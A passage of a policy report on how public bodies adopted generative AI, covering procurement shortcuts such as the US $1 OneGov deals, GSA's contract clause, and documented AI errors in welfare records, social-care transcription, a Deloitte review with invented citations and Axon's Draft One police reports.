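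The department found no evidence that the saved time had made anybody more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement in those who had them. The evaluation was too weak to support a verdict on Copilot, though newspapers and trade sites treated it as one. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary. The evaluators interviewed six colleagues as a control group and watched 11 people do set tasks. They had no reliable way of estimating what the department would have produced without Copilot, so they could easily have missed a modest gain in output.

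Private firms report a similar mismatch. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for Gallup that frequent users across the US workforce spend less time searching and writing, although most notice no change in mental effort. Time saved on writing an email may go into checking it, other work or longer breaks, none of which necessarily increases an organisation's output.

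Trials of particular tasks have also had mixed results. Asylum caseworkers in Britain processed each case faster, but officers in one American police department wrote reports no faster than before. The British Copilot trials tested software from late 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so the savings may be larger today. A trial that measured finished work would be more useful than another survey of minutes saved.

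Whether the 26-minute estimate is right hardly matters for explaining uptake, because staff who believe a tool saves them time will keep using it. In the cross-government trial, 82% of respondents did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

### When saved time turns into more work

About 80% of the generative AI users surveyed by Esnaashari and colleagues said it made them more productive, and 67% said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. But 29% said it had raised what was expected of them. More than half of South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK, the EU and the US. Nearly half of users in technology and digital services also reported them, compared with about 20% in other professions.

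South Africa and the technology sector also had the highest rates of adoption by employers. One interpretation is that workers keep the time they save while their managers don't know about it, but managers who have bought the tool themselves raise workers' targets. The survey can't confirm this, because it was carried out at a single point in time and the South African respondents were younger and more often supervisors. If this interpretation is right, heavy workloads could push staff towards AI at first but be no lighter a few years later. The Department for Business and Trade saw a mild version of this effect, with people taking on tasks only because they had Copilot.

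### Staff initiative

The other common explanation is that employees tried the tools and liked them. Makridis points out that generative AI is cheap, needs little training and doesn't depend on the IT department, so people can experiment without waiting for a formal programme. Use by age fits this explanation better than it fits workload, since paperwork seems unlikely to fall mostly on the young. In the international survey, 77% of public employees under 30 had used generative AI, and the share fell with each older group to 56% among those over 60.

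Other surveys have found similar patterns. *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes US research in which adoption was spread across many professions but shallow within each, and depended heavily on workers' own willingness to learn. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a small Scottish survey of 130 public sector staff, which found that AI tools were in everyday use in public services, although respondents' trust in them averaged only 4.5 out of 10. Many doubted that any senior leaders had worked out what AI was for, so staff seem to have started using it without waiting for a plan.

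Managers, however, seem to set many of the limits on staff initiative. Gallup found that 65% of US public employees with strong support from their manager used AI frequently, compared with 37% of those with little support. Both figures are far above the public-sector average of 21%, so they must describe a subset of staff, probably those whose employers had already introduced AI. Gallup sells management advice, which is a reason for caution about its conclusion that managers are decisive. Enthusiasts may also describe their managers as more supportive, or choose to work for supportive managers. But the British trial offers some independent evidence that managers matter, since staff at the Department for Business and Trade told evaluators that they used Copilot less when colleagues and line managers were hesitant about it.

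Uncertainty about the rules also holds people back. Blake reports that 19% of the InnovateUS trainees who had never used generative AI did not know whether they were allowed to use it at work. Some of them presumably have long queues of work and would welcome the help. Other workers who are just as busy and unsure open personal accounts anyway.

The two explanations are compatible, and many employees probably start out of curiosity and continue because they are busy. The evidence is better on who starts. Younger staff, supervisors and people in technical jobs use the tools most. Social workers and police officers, whose caseloads are often cited as a reason to adopt AI quickly, use them least.

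## Government mandates, cheap vendor offers and purchasing exemptions

Social workers appear to wait for their employers to provide AI tools, so purchasing decisions may matter most in services where mistakes do the most harm. These purchases have become much easier since 2025, as political leaders have told agencies to adopt AI and vendors have offered it to them almost free. Easier purchasing affects oversight as well as the speed of adoption, because most formal checks on a public body's software are part of the buying process.

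### How a public body buys software

Staff normally begin by describing what they need. Buyers study the market and invite suppliers to bid, and a panel compares the bids before the public body signs a contract. Rival bids can expose a high price or an exaggerated claim. Security specialists check whether the product would put the body's systems at risk, and privacy officials check what personal data it would handle. The contract sets out what the vendor may do with the data, whether the buyer can test the product and how the buyer can leave.

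The US government adapted this process to AI in memorandum M-25-22, the Executive Office of the President's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It covers contracts that agencies put out to tender or renew from about the end of September 2025. Agencies must list the likely risks before they buy, judge early on whether the system will probably have high-impact uses, and test the products on offer as far as practicable. Contracts must bar vendors from training their commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, and must let the agency keep evaluating the tool after buying it. Agencies should run those evaluations on data the vendor cannot see, so that it cannot tune the product to the test.

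An agency that did all this would have a fair chance of discovering that its summariser drops qualifications, if someone thought to test for omissions. However, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the memorandum as a way to ease AI adoption. The administration promised to remove burdensome reporting requirements and to hold AI to the existing process for government IT, without "new layers of approvals".

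### Ways round the process

A procurement exemption is a rule or practice that lets a public body obtain a tool without full competition or scrutiny. The InnovateUS workshop for public employees, *How Governments Are Buying AI Now*, covers pilots, embedded features and shadow AI as well as large formal deals. Small purchases, direct awards and framework contracts also let agencies skip part of the procurement process.

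A government employee can open a free consumer account by clicking to accept the company's standard terms, without any official having compared the product with its rivals, examined its security or negotiated how the company handles the data.

Free pilots bypass competitive tendering because the public body pays nothing. Some agencies may still carry out security and privacy reviews. A pilot also weakens any later competition, since staff will already know one product and none of its rivals. Agencies may not learn from each other's bad experiences either. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that government had no systematic way of gathering lessons from pilots, according to *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (Sanchez-Graells, 2025), a set of posts by a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol.

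**Small purchases** can also skip competition. Since October 2025, US federal officials have been able to spend up to $15,000 without seeking rival quotes. OpenAI's normal licence fee for government is $15 per user a month, so a year's licences for 80 people would cost $14,400, before any charge for usage. If those 80 people were caseworkers, each with as many renewals as the one in Anna Berg's invented case, they could put 2,400 files a week through a tool bought without competing quotes. The threshold is based on price, which is a poor guide to how many people the tool affects.

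In a **direct award**, a public body gives a contract to a chosen supplier without competition. The body can still review security and privacy and negotiate terms, but it has less bargaining power because the supplier knows it has no rival. The law usually requires a reason, such as that only one company can supply what the body needs.

**Framework contracts** are umbrella agreements that a central buyer negotiates with many suppliers, so that individual agencies can order without running their own tender. Suppliers compete to join the framework or meet its conditions, but often nobody compares their products on the particular task an agency needs done. This exemption is the easiest to defend, because a small county that orders from a good framework may get better security and terms than it could have negotiated alone.

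**AI features inside existing software** can avoid all the checks, because the agency reviewed the software before the feature existed. The memorandum M-25-22 doesn't close this gap, because it exempts any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. Officials decide whether a product qualifies by asking whether it is widely sold to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that suggests text would probably be exempt, while one that an agency bought mainly for its AI would not. A vendor that adds a summarising button to an office suite could therefore give every caseworker generative AI without the memorandum applying.

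### The dollar deals

In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, OMB gave every federal agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer and the largest agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI.

Vendors then made adoption very cheap. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buyer, runs a programme called OneGov that negotiates prices for all agencies at once. GSA (2025) announced in August that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, would be available for $1 per agency. Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, and a GSA official said these had made the technology available to about 3.4 million people.

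Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". That is a reasonable aim, but it amounts to a procurement exemption. GSA (2026) credited the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 for each employee with access, including any who never logged in. These are savings only if agencies would otherwise have bought the same tools at a higher price, and many would presumably have bought fewer or none.

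Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the price hid the real cost. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, warns buyers about suppliers who bid below cost to get in and recover the money later. Tillipman told a webinar that the deals may not create technical lock-in, where an agency's data or systems work with only one product. She was more worried about habit. "Most people just stay with whatever it is," she said, because switching products is a pain. She argued that agencies would lose their leverage by the time the offers ended, so they needed to secure terms before then.

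The offers began to run out in September 2026. OpenAI replaced its $1 price with a 27-month agreement under which agencies pay for what they use, at half the normal rate. It also waived the $15 monthly licence fee (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Anthropic extended its offer by a month, then moved to usage pricing with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). Google has kept its $0.47 price by extending its deal twice, most recently to the end of February 2027 (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026). GSA's own AI platform, USAi, had been free to agencies but began charging them in September.

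Under usage pricing, an agency pays for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Summarising a sixty-page case file therefore costs far more than drafting an email. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which says customers struggle to predict these bills because vendors are not open about how they count tokens. An analyst at Forrester, a rival firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

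Agencies have not yet faced the jump to full price that critics feared, and a discount of 40% or 50% with no minimum is a decent outcome for a buyer with little leverage. But events at the Department of Health and Human Services support Tillipman's point about dependence. The department gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025. As the cheap offer neared its end in October 2026, the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, then hold a broader contest between AI suppliers (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). It wanted to keep Claude running for the workforce (Bruce, 2026, *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*). By then staff had been using Claude for ten months, and any rival would have to be good enough to justify retraining the whole department.

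### GSA's contract clause

GSA has since tightened the terms on which agencies buy. At the end of September 2026, it issued a standard clause for contracts involving large language models, effective 19 October. It used a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that can become policy before formal rulemaking, which will follow.

The clause closes some of the gaps that the exemptions leave. M-25-22 exempts many embedded features, but the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It also overrides any terms that an employee accepts by clicking a box (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The clause does not apply when the government neither requires nor uses the product's language model and the model does not process government data.

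Several provisions give agencies powers they often lacked. The government may run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven days to report any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety limits or makes the output less accurate. That should make it harder for a vendor to replace an approved model without the agency noticing. But the contractor decides whether a change is material, and may not know how an update affects the summaries the model produces for a particular benefits office.

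Earlier drafts caused a political dispute. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA's June 2026 draft banned vendors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and was among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops the disputed phrase and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. It also exempts fully open models, whose makers publish their code and training data, from some rules on foreign control, but not models whose makers publish only the weights, the numbers that determine how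 a model behaves.

Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final terms a significant improvement but said they still left officials some room to pressure vendors for political reasons. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, singled out the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she said could mean very different things to different people. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the improvements but said parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to government.

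The clause is too new for anyone to know whether officials will use these powers. It allows the government to run tests, but an agency can go years without doing so. Its main purpose is to protect government data, and someone in Berg's position would benefit only if an official ran the tests and acted on the results.

### Memoranda and council purchasing in Britain

The UK has also sought close relations with AI companies. In 2025 its technology department signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are non-binding statements that the two sides intend to cooperate. The purchasing rules do not apply to these memoranda because the government buys nothing through them. They may still give the companies early conversations with officials about what departments need, which their rivals lack. If a department later buys from one of these companies, outsiders will find it hard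 to tell whether those conversations influenced what it asked for.

The Procurement Act 2023 has applied to purchases since February 2025. It permits direct awards on listed grounds and generally requires the buyer to publish a notice first, so competitors can object. The law doesn't deal specifically with AI, and a notice helps only if officials know what they are buying. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that too few people in government have digital commercial skills and that departments awarded digital contracts without enough preparation. Sanchez-Graells reads those findings as a strong argument for adopting AI more slowly.

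Councils have even fewer specialists. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute study of how local government in England buys AI, drew on interviews and a workshop with buyers, technology companies and regulators. Participants said some purchasing teams were buying AI because they felt pressure to innovate, save money and not fall behind. Buyers had little time to check suppliers' claims and often couldn't see the product's data or inner workings. A few large suppliers dominated the market, leaving councils little choice.

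Official guidance did not help much. The institute had earlier examined 16 pieces of guidance and legislation for council buyers and found more than 50 different terms for social benefit and related ideas, with no standard way to weigh social benefit against value for money. Machirori and Studman call their research small, and it predates both the new procurement law and the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. It also did not cover AI upgrades to existing software. But it weakens the assumption that a tool has had proper scrutiny because a council bought it through the normal process, since a council can complete every step and still rely on the vendor's claims.

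### Whether contracts can do a regulator's work

Albert Sanchez-Graells thinks governments are asking too much of their buyers. He made the argument in *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a University of Bristol briefing on the UK government's 2023 plan to leave AI to existing regulators. No regulator was responsible for monitoring AI across the public sector, so in practice the task fell to whoever signed the contract, an arrangement he calls "regulation by contract".

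He argues that buyers are poorly placed to regulate and that contracts are the wrong instrument for it. Buyers lack digital skills, and hiring consultants to fill the gap brings risks of its own. They also have a conflict of interest, because the body that must protect claimants from a bad tool also wants that tool to clear its backlog. Precise contract requirements are hard to write for something as complex as AI, and procurement rules limit how prescriptive a buyer can be and oblige it to consider alternatives. There are no agreed methods for measuring qualities such as explainability. If buyers rely on industry standards instead, the companies end up writing the rules.

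Sanchez-Graells wants an independent authority to certify standards and license AI before public bodies deploy it. This would deal with the conflict of interest, since the authority would have no backlog of its own. But the authority would take years to set up and staff, and would have to compete for the scarce experts that departments cannot recruit.

For now, procurement is the only way many public bodies can influence AI suppliers. A council can't fine OpenAI or order it to open its records, but it can refuse to sign until the contract includes a right to test. Machirori and Studman accept much of Sanchez-Graells's diagnosis, yet they want to strengthen procurement through a national taskforce that would write contract templates and train buyers. Their approach could help a council that is due to sign next month, but the templates don't exist yet.

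Public bodies have so far made little use of contract terms to oversee AI. FAS analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Provisions on transparency made up 5.3%, and those on fairness and accountability 2.4%. Counting provisions is a crude measure, because one well-drafted provision can matter more than ten weak ones. But some of these contracts run for a decade or more, so a state that left out a right to test the AI may wait years to get one.

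Large buyers have trouble too. A threat to stop buying carries less weight once the buyer depends on the product. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes American regulation by contract as "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". The paper begins with the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 while the military reportedly went on using Claude in operations in Iran.

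Contracts can still secure protections such as access for testing, limits on what vendors do with data, and notice when a model changes. But they are a poor way to decide whether an AI summary should be used in a disability claim at all, because the agency and the vendor both want the purchase to go ahead and the claimant is not a party to the contract.

### Which explanation of uptake fits best

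Workload, staff initiative, political mandates and easy purchasing are four possible explanations for the fast uptake. Each implies a different pattern of when and where use should have grown.

The timing suggests that mandates and cheap offers were not the original cause. In Gallup's polling, use among US public employees was rising quickly well before M-25-21 or the $1 deals, and it grew slightly more slowly over the period that included them. In Britain, most of the public sector workers surveyed two months after the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan had already tried generative AI. Workload doesn't explain the timing either, since public services were overstretched for years before ChatGPT existed. The trigger was the arrival of a free tool that anyone could open in a browser, which best fits the explanation that staff began using it on their own initiative.

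The same data cannot rule out a later effect, because Gallup's series ends just as the health department gave its staff Claude in December 2025, and most of the OneGov orders may have taken effect after that. Mandates also did not start organisational adoption, since federal generative AI projects had already jumped in 2024, under the stricter rules that M-25-21 later replaced.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that official purchasing is not what gets people started with generative AI. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, employer adoption was higher in the UK than in the EU countries, but more EU respondents had used the technology. The make-up of the EU sample probably exaggerates the contrast. South Africa was high on both measures, so purchasing may well increase use even where it doesn't start it.

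Differences between professions are the most informative evidence on what drives uptake. Low use in welfare and policing suggests that workload alone does not explain it, and teachers' readiness to start using AI without their employers is consistent with staff initiative playing a part. If larger surveys confirm that social workers wait for an approved tool, mandates and purchasing exemptions will have the most influence in the services that make the most sensitive decisions.

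The end of the cheap offers should be a better test of whether low prices or staff demand drove use. Agencies now pay OpenAI and Anthropic by the token, and Google's offer is due to expire in February 2027. If managers ration access and staff lose interest, price was driving much of the use. If staff turn to personal accounts instead, the demand was their own, and rationing will have pushed them back to tools that no agency contract covers.

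## Errors in welfare and social care

Welfare agencies did serious harm with simple software long before vendors offered them chatbots. Two scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, show how large that harm can be and how long governments take to put it right.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's welfare agency began testing Robodebt in 2015 and launched it nationally the next year. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, so someone who worked for six months and claimed for the other six appeared to have cheated. The agency then demanded repayment and left people to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.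 Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after learning of their debts. Critics had explained the flaw publicly by early 2017, but the government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. It announced refunds in 2020, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

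The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a risk model from 2013 to choose which applications to inspect. The model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and officials saw a score without the reasons for it. Harsh recovery rules made the consequences much worse, because the authority could demand back everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families, and some lost their homes. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and officials were still working through compensation claims years later. Other Dutch fraud-detection projects have also failed, including SyRI, which a court stopped in 2020, and a scoring pilot that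 Amsterdam abandoned.

### Invented statements in care records

Nobody has shown that generative AI has harmed welfare claimants on anything like that scale. In the best-documented cases, errors reached official documents, or nearly did, but there is no evidence that a claimant lost money or care as a result. Other cases are only warnings so far. A much-repeated example from British social work shows how easily warnings are confused with documented errors.

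For *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of the AI transcription tools that many councils now use, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). One social worker described a draft note that said someone had experienced suicidal ideation, although nobody had mentioned it in the conversation. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, told a webinar that the social worker deleted the claim before the note reached the council's system (CELCIS, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*). The charity CARE has written of erroneous warnings of this kind in people's care records. If it meant this case, it overstated what happened, because the social worker had already removed the error.

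Other errors were less dramatic and probably easier to miss. Tools misspelt names or put the wrong person in the record. One draft focused on the weather and somebody's pets when the social worker wanted it to record the distressing arguments a child's parents were having at home. Another interviewee said the way her tool referred to children was "horrific" and spent a long time correcting it.

None of the social workers believed that errors had got into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. These second-hand reports are the best evidence that fabrications are getting past review, but they are weak, because the colleagues may have made the mistakes without AI. Bruff said it was hard to tell how often errors occurred because councils' evaluations focused on time saved. Health care has slightly better data. The University of Western Australia's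 *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* cites a study of several AI scribes, tools that write up medical consultations, in which every scribe made errors and about half the samples contained factual inaccuracies. Medical consultations differ from social workers' visits, so the rate may not apply to social care.

The safeguard is the social worker's own review. Some told the institute that they read the draft in two minutes, while others went line by line and saved no time. Dumfries and Galloway, a rural Scottish council with about 300 regular users of a tool called Magic Notes, requires staff to edit every note and managers to check quality. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, said in the same webinar that this extra check should ensure records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. The check is a sensible way to stop staff pasting in generic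 text, but it could also make AI-written passages harder to identify later, whereas Bruff wants decision-makers to be able to identify them more easily.

Members of the public seem to care a great deal about whether someone checks the AI's summary. Jed Meers and colleagues at the Administrative Fairness Lab, a university research group, showed carers in England different versions of an imaginary care assessment. The carers rated the assessment much less fair on almost every measure when the account did not mention such a check.

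### When the recording has gone

A parent may not see a care record until care proceedings begin, months after the conversation it describes, and by then the recording may no longer exist. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some transcription tools delete audio within 30 days as standard. Lefley also argues that some tools fabricate partly by design, because their language models fill gaps left by silence or poor sound with plausible text. If a note said that a parent had talked of suicide and the parent denied it, the court might have no recording to check.

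Lefley also warned that a parent who did say something damaging could deny it and blame the AI, knowing that no recording could prove otherwise. So far these are warnings, and she did not point to a family court that had relied on a fabricated note. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced a drive to spread AI through social care.

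In the English family case *Cornwall County Council v M*, an independent social worker wrote five parenting and kinship assessments for proceedings about three children. In the second, replying to questions, she said she had made limited use of Microsoft Copilot, had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. Later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting, including a remark that a shorter version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) infers that she had not reviewed those reports before submitting them. The judge saw no significant issue with using Copilot to transcribe conversations and correct grammar. He added that the rule requiring experts to account for other people's contributions to their reports could extend to AI.

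The Copilot comments left in the report show that checking failed, but they contained no fabrications about the family. The error came to light only because the comments were so obviously out of place. An invented remark attributed to a parent would have looked like the rest of the report. The Transparency Project also notes that social workers giving evidence months after a meeting may struggle to recognise the AI's version of it.

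### A welfare review with invented sources

The Targeted Compliance Framework is the set of rules and software that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. In December 2024 the employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the system behind it was working as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it on its website. The report cost about A$440,000.

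Several of the report's sources did not exist. It cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that she had written neither. It gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point about software design, although the article criticises excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) adds that the report included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The report's summary of the Amato case, which had led to the end of Robodebt, also contained errors.

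Deloitte's reviewers should have caught these errors, and the department had a chance to catch them before publication. Instead, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, alerted the media, according to Newsday (2025). Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and later confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that when Deloitte staff apologised, they called the errors poorly transcribed citations and never mentioned AI.

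The department demanded the return of the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the price. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and issued a corrected report. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

There is no evidence that the invented references caused any jobseeker to lose a payment. Deloitte says they do not affect its findings and recommendations, which may well be true, since much of the report concerned software rather than case law. But Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review behind that assurance. Invented references are unusually easy to catch, because any reader who knows the field can look one up and find that the book does not exist, yet neither organisation caught these.

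### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's state employment agency is using generative AI to draft rulings on whether unemployed people were wrongly refused benefits. The agency was short of staff and had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding in 2024, about 1,500 of them dating from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The tool reads the transcript of an appeal hearing, applies state law and drafts a decision, which a human must verify. Gizmodo reports that the agency built the tool with Google's Vertex AI Studio, a cloud service for adapting existing models. The tool draws on a database of Nevada's unemployment law and past appeals, and the contract bars Google from using the confidential data for anything else.

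The only documented problem arose in testing. The agency had hoped to start using the tool in summer 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed it, and the agency was still rolling it out in March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency deserves credit for holding up deployment over a poor test result, but the delay also casts doubt on the early publicity. In May 2025, officials had already said that the tool made the process four times quicker, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). A time saving measured before the tool was accurate enough to use is weak evidence of how much time it will save once referees have to find its mistakes.

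The other criticisms are warnings. State lawmakers questioned whether the tool was transparent and whether claimants had consented to its use. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece, objects that claimants cannot opt out and might not know that AI drafted the ruling, but it does not identify a claimant who lost an appeal because of the tool.

The warnings are worth taking seriously because the tool is used in appeals, which are how claimants get an agency's mistakes corrected. Under Nevada law, a court that later reviews the case must accept the facts established on appeal if evidence supports them. A claimant could challenge a wholly invented fact, which no evidence would support, but would find it much harder to challenge a ruling that mentioned the employer's evidence and left out the claimant's explanation.

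### Letters to the DWP

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most benefits, receives about 25,000 letters and documents a day that do not fit any of its standard forms. It now uses two AI tools to process them. One searches for signs that the writer may be at risk, such as mentions of suicide or domestic violence, and the other sorts letters by subject, such as a change of address.

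Neither tool writes text, though the department trained both using a large language model, according to its public record. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* identifies the model as BART, which Facebook's AI researchers built. BART turns each label into a statement, for example that the writer is in financial hardship, and estimates whether the letter supports it. It can overlook a letter from someone in danger, though it cannot invent a sentence in someone's file.

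The published testing was thin. Developers tested the model on at least 15 artificial letters for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. The model passed, according to the record, which gives no accuracy figure. Even if it sorted all 15 letters on a theme correctly, its true error rate on that theme could plausibly be as high as 18%. The department then ran a limited live trial and checked the model's output by hand each day. This was a better test, but the department has not published those results either. It says it found no key risk at any stage.

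An analytics team checks the daily list of people the scanner has flagged to remove false alarms, but it would not see the letters the scanner missed. Those still go through the ordinary process, where a member of staff should read them, so their senders are no worse off than before unless staff come to assume that the scanner has already picked out the urgent letters. No error with these tools has been publicly documented, and the department says they do not influence benefit decisions.

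The DWP also worked on tools much closer to the one in Anna Berg's invented case. One of them, Aigent, was meant to speed up personal independence payment, a disability benefit, by summarising evidence for decision letters. The Independent reported that the department had dropped at least half a dozen prototypes, including Aigent, which it had held up as an example of AI's potential only months earlier. Dropping Aigent may show that testing worked, or only that the tool was expensive or hard to scale. Either way, claimants avoided a risk that would have been difficult to measure.

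### One wrong rule, or many scattered errors

Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to everyone, so the reasoning in Amato's case, which concerned a single debt, also applied to hundreds of thousands of others listed in the agency's database. Victims could also recognise one another through the similar stories they shared online under the hashtag #NotMyDebt.

Fabrications by generative AI vary from one record to the next, so they don't leave a pattern that connects them. One family's record may contain an invented threat and another the wrong child's name, and a lawyer who proves the first error has no evidence of the second. To each family, the error looks like a social worker's carelessness.

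Such errors would be hard to find by spot checks, as a rough calculation with invented rates illustrates. Suppose a council has 300 social workers who each use a transcription tool to produce ten notes a week, and one note in 200 contains a serious fabrication. If the social workers catch nine out of ten, about 78 fabrications a year enter the files. An inspector who picked 100 finished notes at random would have about a one in twenty chance of finding even one of them.

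Some generative errors, however, follow a pattern. Sam Rickman and colleagues at the London School of Economics (LSE) asked language models to summarise real care notes twice, changing only the person's gender. With Google's Gemma model, words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared more often in summaries about men, while similar needs in women were more often omitted or described in milder terms. A social worker checking one woman's summary might find every sentence true and never notice the pattern. The researchers found it by comparing thousands of summaries, and a council or vendor could do the same before a tool is bought. LSE notes that it is unclear which models councils are using.

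Robodebt ran for well over two years after its flaw became public, so finding a pattern of errors does not guarantee a quick correction. With AI fabrications, agencies often don't keep the evidence needed to find them in the first place. Police and prosecutors in England and Wales already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it. Lefley doubts that vendors will change their tools unprompted, so councils would have to ask them to keep the audio too.

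## Errors in policing

Social workers' transcription tools may delete the audio within weeks. American police usually still have the recording, because officers wear body cameras and departments keep the footage as evidence. But a lawyer who suspects that software put a false statement into an officer's report may still be unable to prove it, because the software's draft no longer exists.

### How Draft One writes a report

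Axon, which dominates the American market for body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft police reports from a transcript of the camera's audio, not the video. The transcript would not show a suspect silently reaching for his waistband, for example, so the draft contains bracketed gaps where officers can add what they saw. According to EFF, officers can also delete the brackets without adding anything.

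Officers must then sign an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed and edited it to match their own recollection. They paste the text into the department's records system, and the draft disappears when they close the window, so nobody can later tell which sentences the officer wrote or whether running the same recording again would have produced a different account. Axon told a Colorado department that a bug had, at least three times, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

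Axon deliberately deletes the drafts that Draft One writes. One of its directors has defended this by pointing out that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version either. The comparison is weak because Draft One's first version comes from software rather than from the witness, and the officer's corrections would show what the software got wrong.

Officers' corrections are also valuable to Axon. Axon (2025) describes using a language model to summarise the edits and a second pass to remove personal details, and says it will keep the resulting insights indefinitely. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes plans for Draft One to learn each department's preferred style from its edits. The company can therefore learn from the differences between the draft and the final report, but defendants cannot see them.

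### The officer who became a frog

The best-known Draft One error is also one of the least harmful. In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software when an officer's body camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The draft report said the officer had turned into a frog, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Someone noticed the error before the department submitted the report.

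The department was comparing two-month free trials of Draft One and Code Four, a product from a start-up founded by two 19-year-old university dropouts. WDBO quoted a sergeant as saying the episode was when the department "learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". The department still defended the software, saying it had saved six to eight hours of paperwork.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has a similar account, possibly of the same report. In this version, the film was *Harry Potter*, and the draft included a magic book that granted wishes. The reader who described it recalled thinking "this really looks like an officer wrote it" before reaching the part about the frog.

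### Why a believable error does more harm

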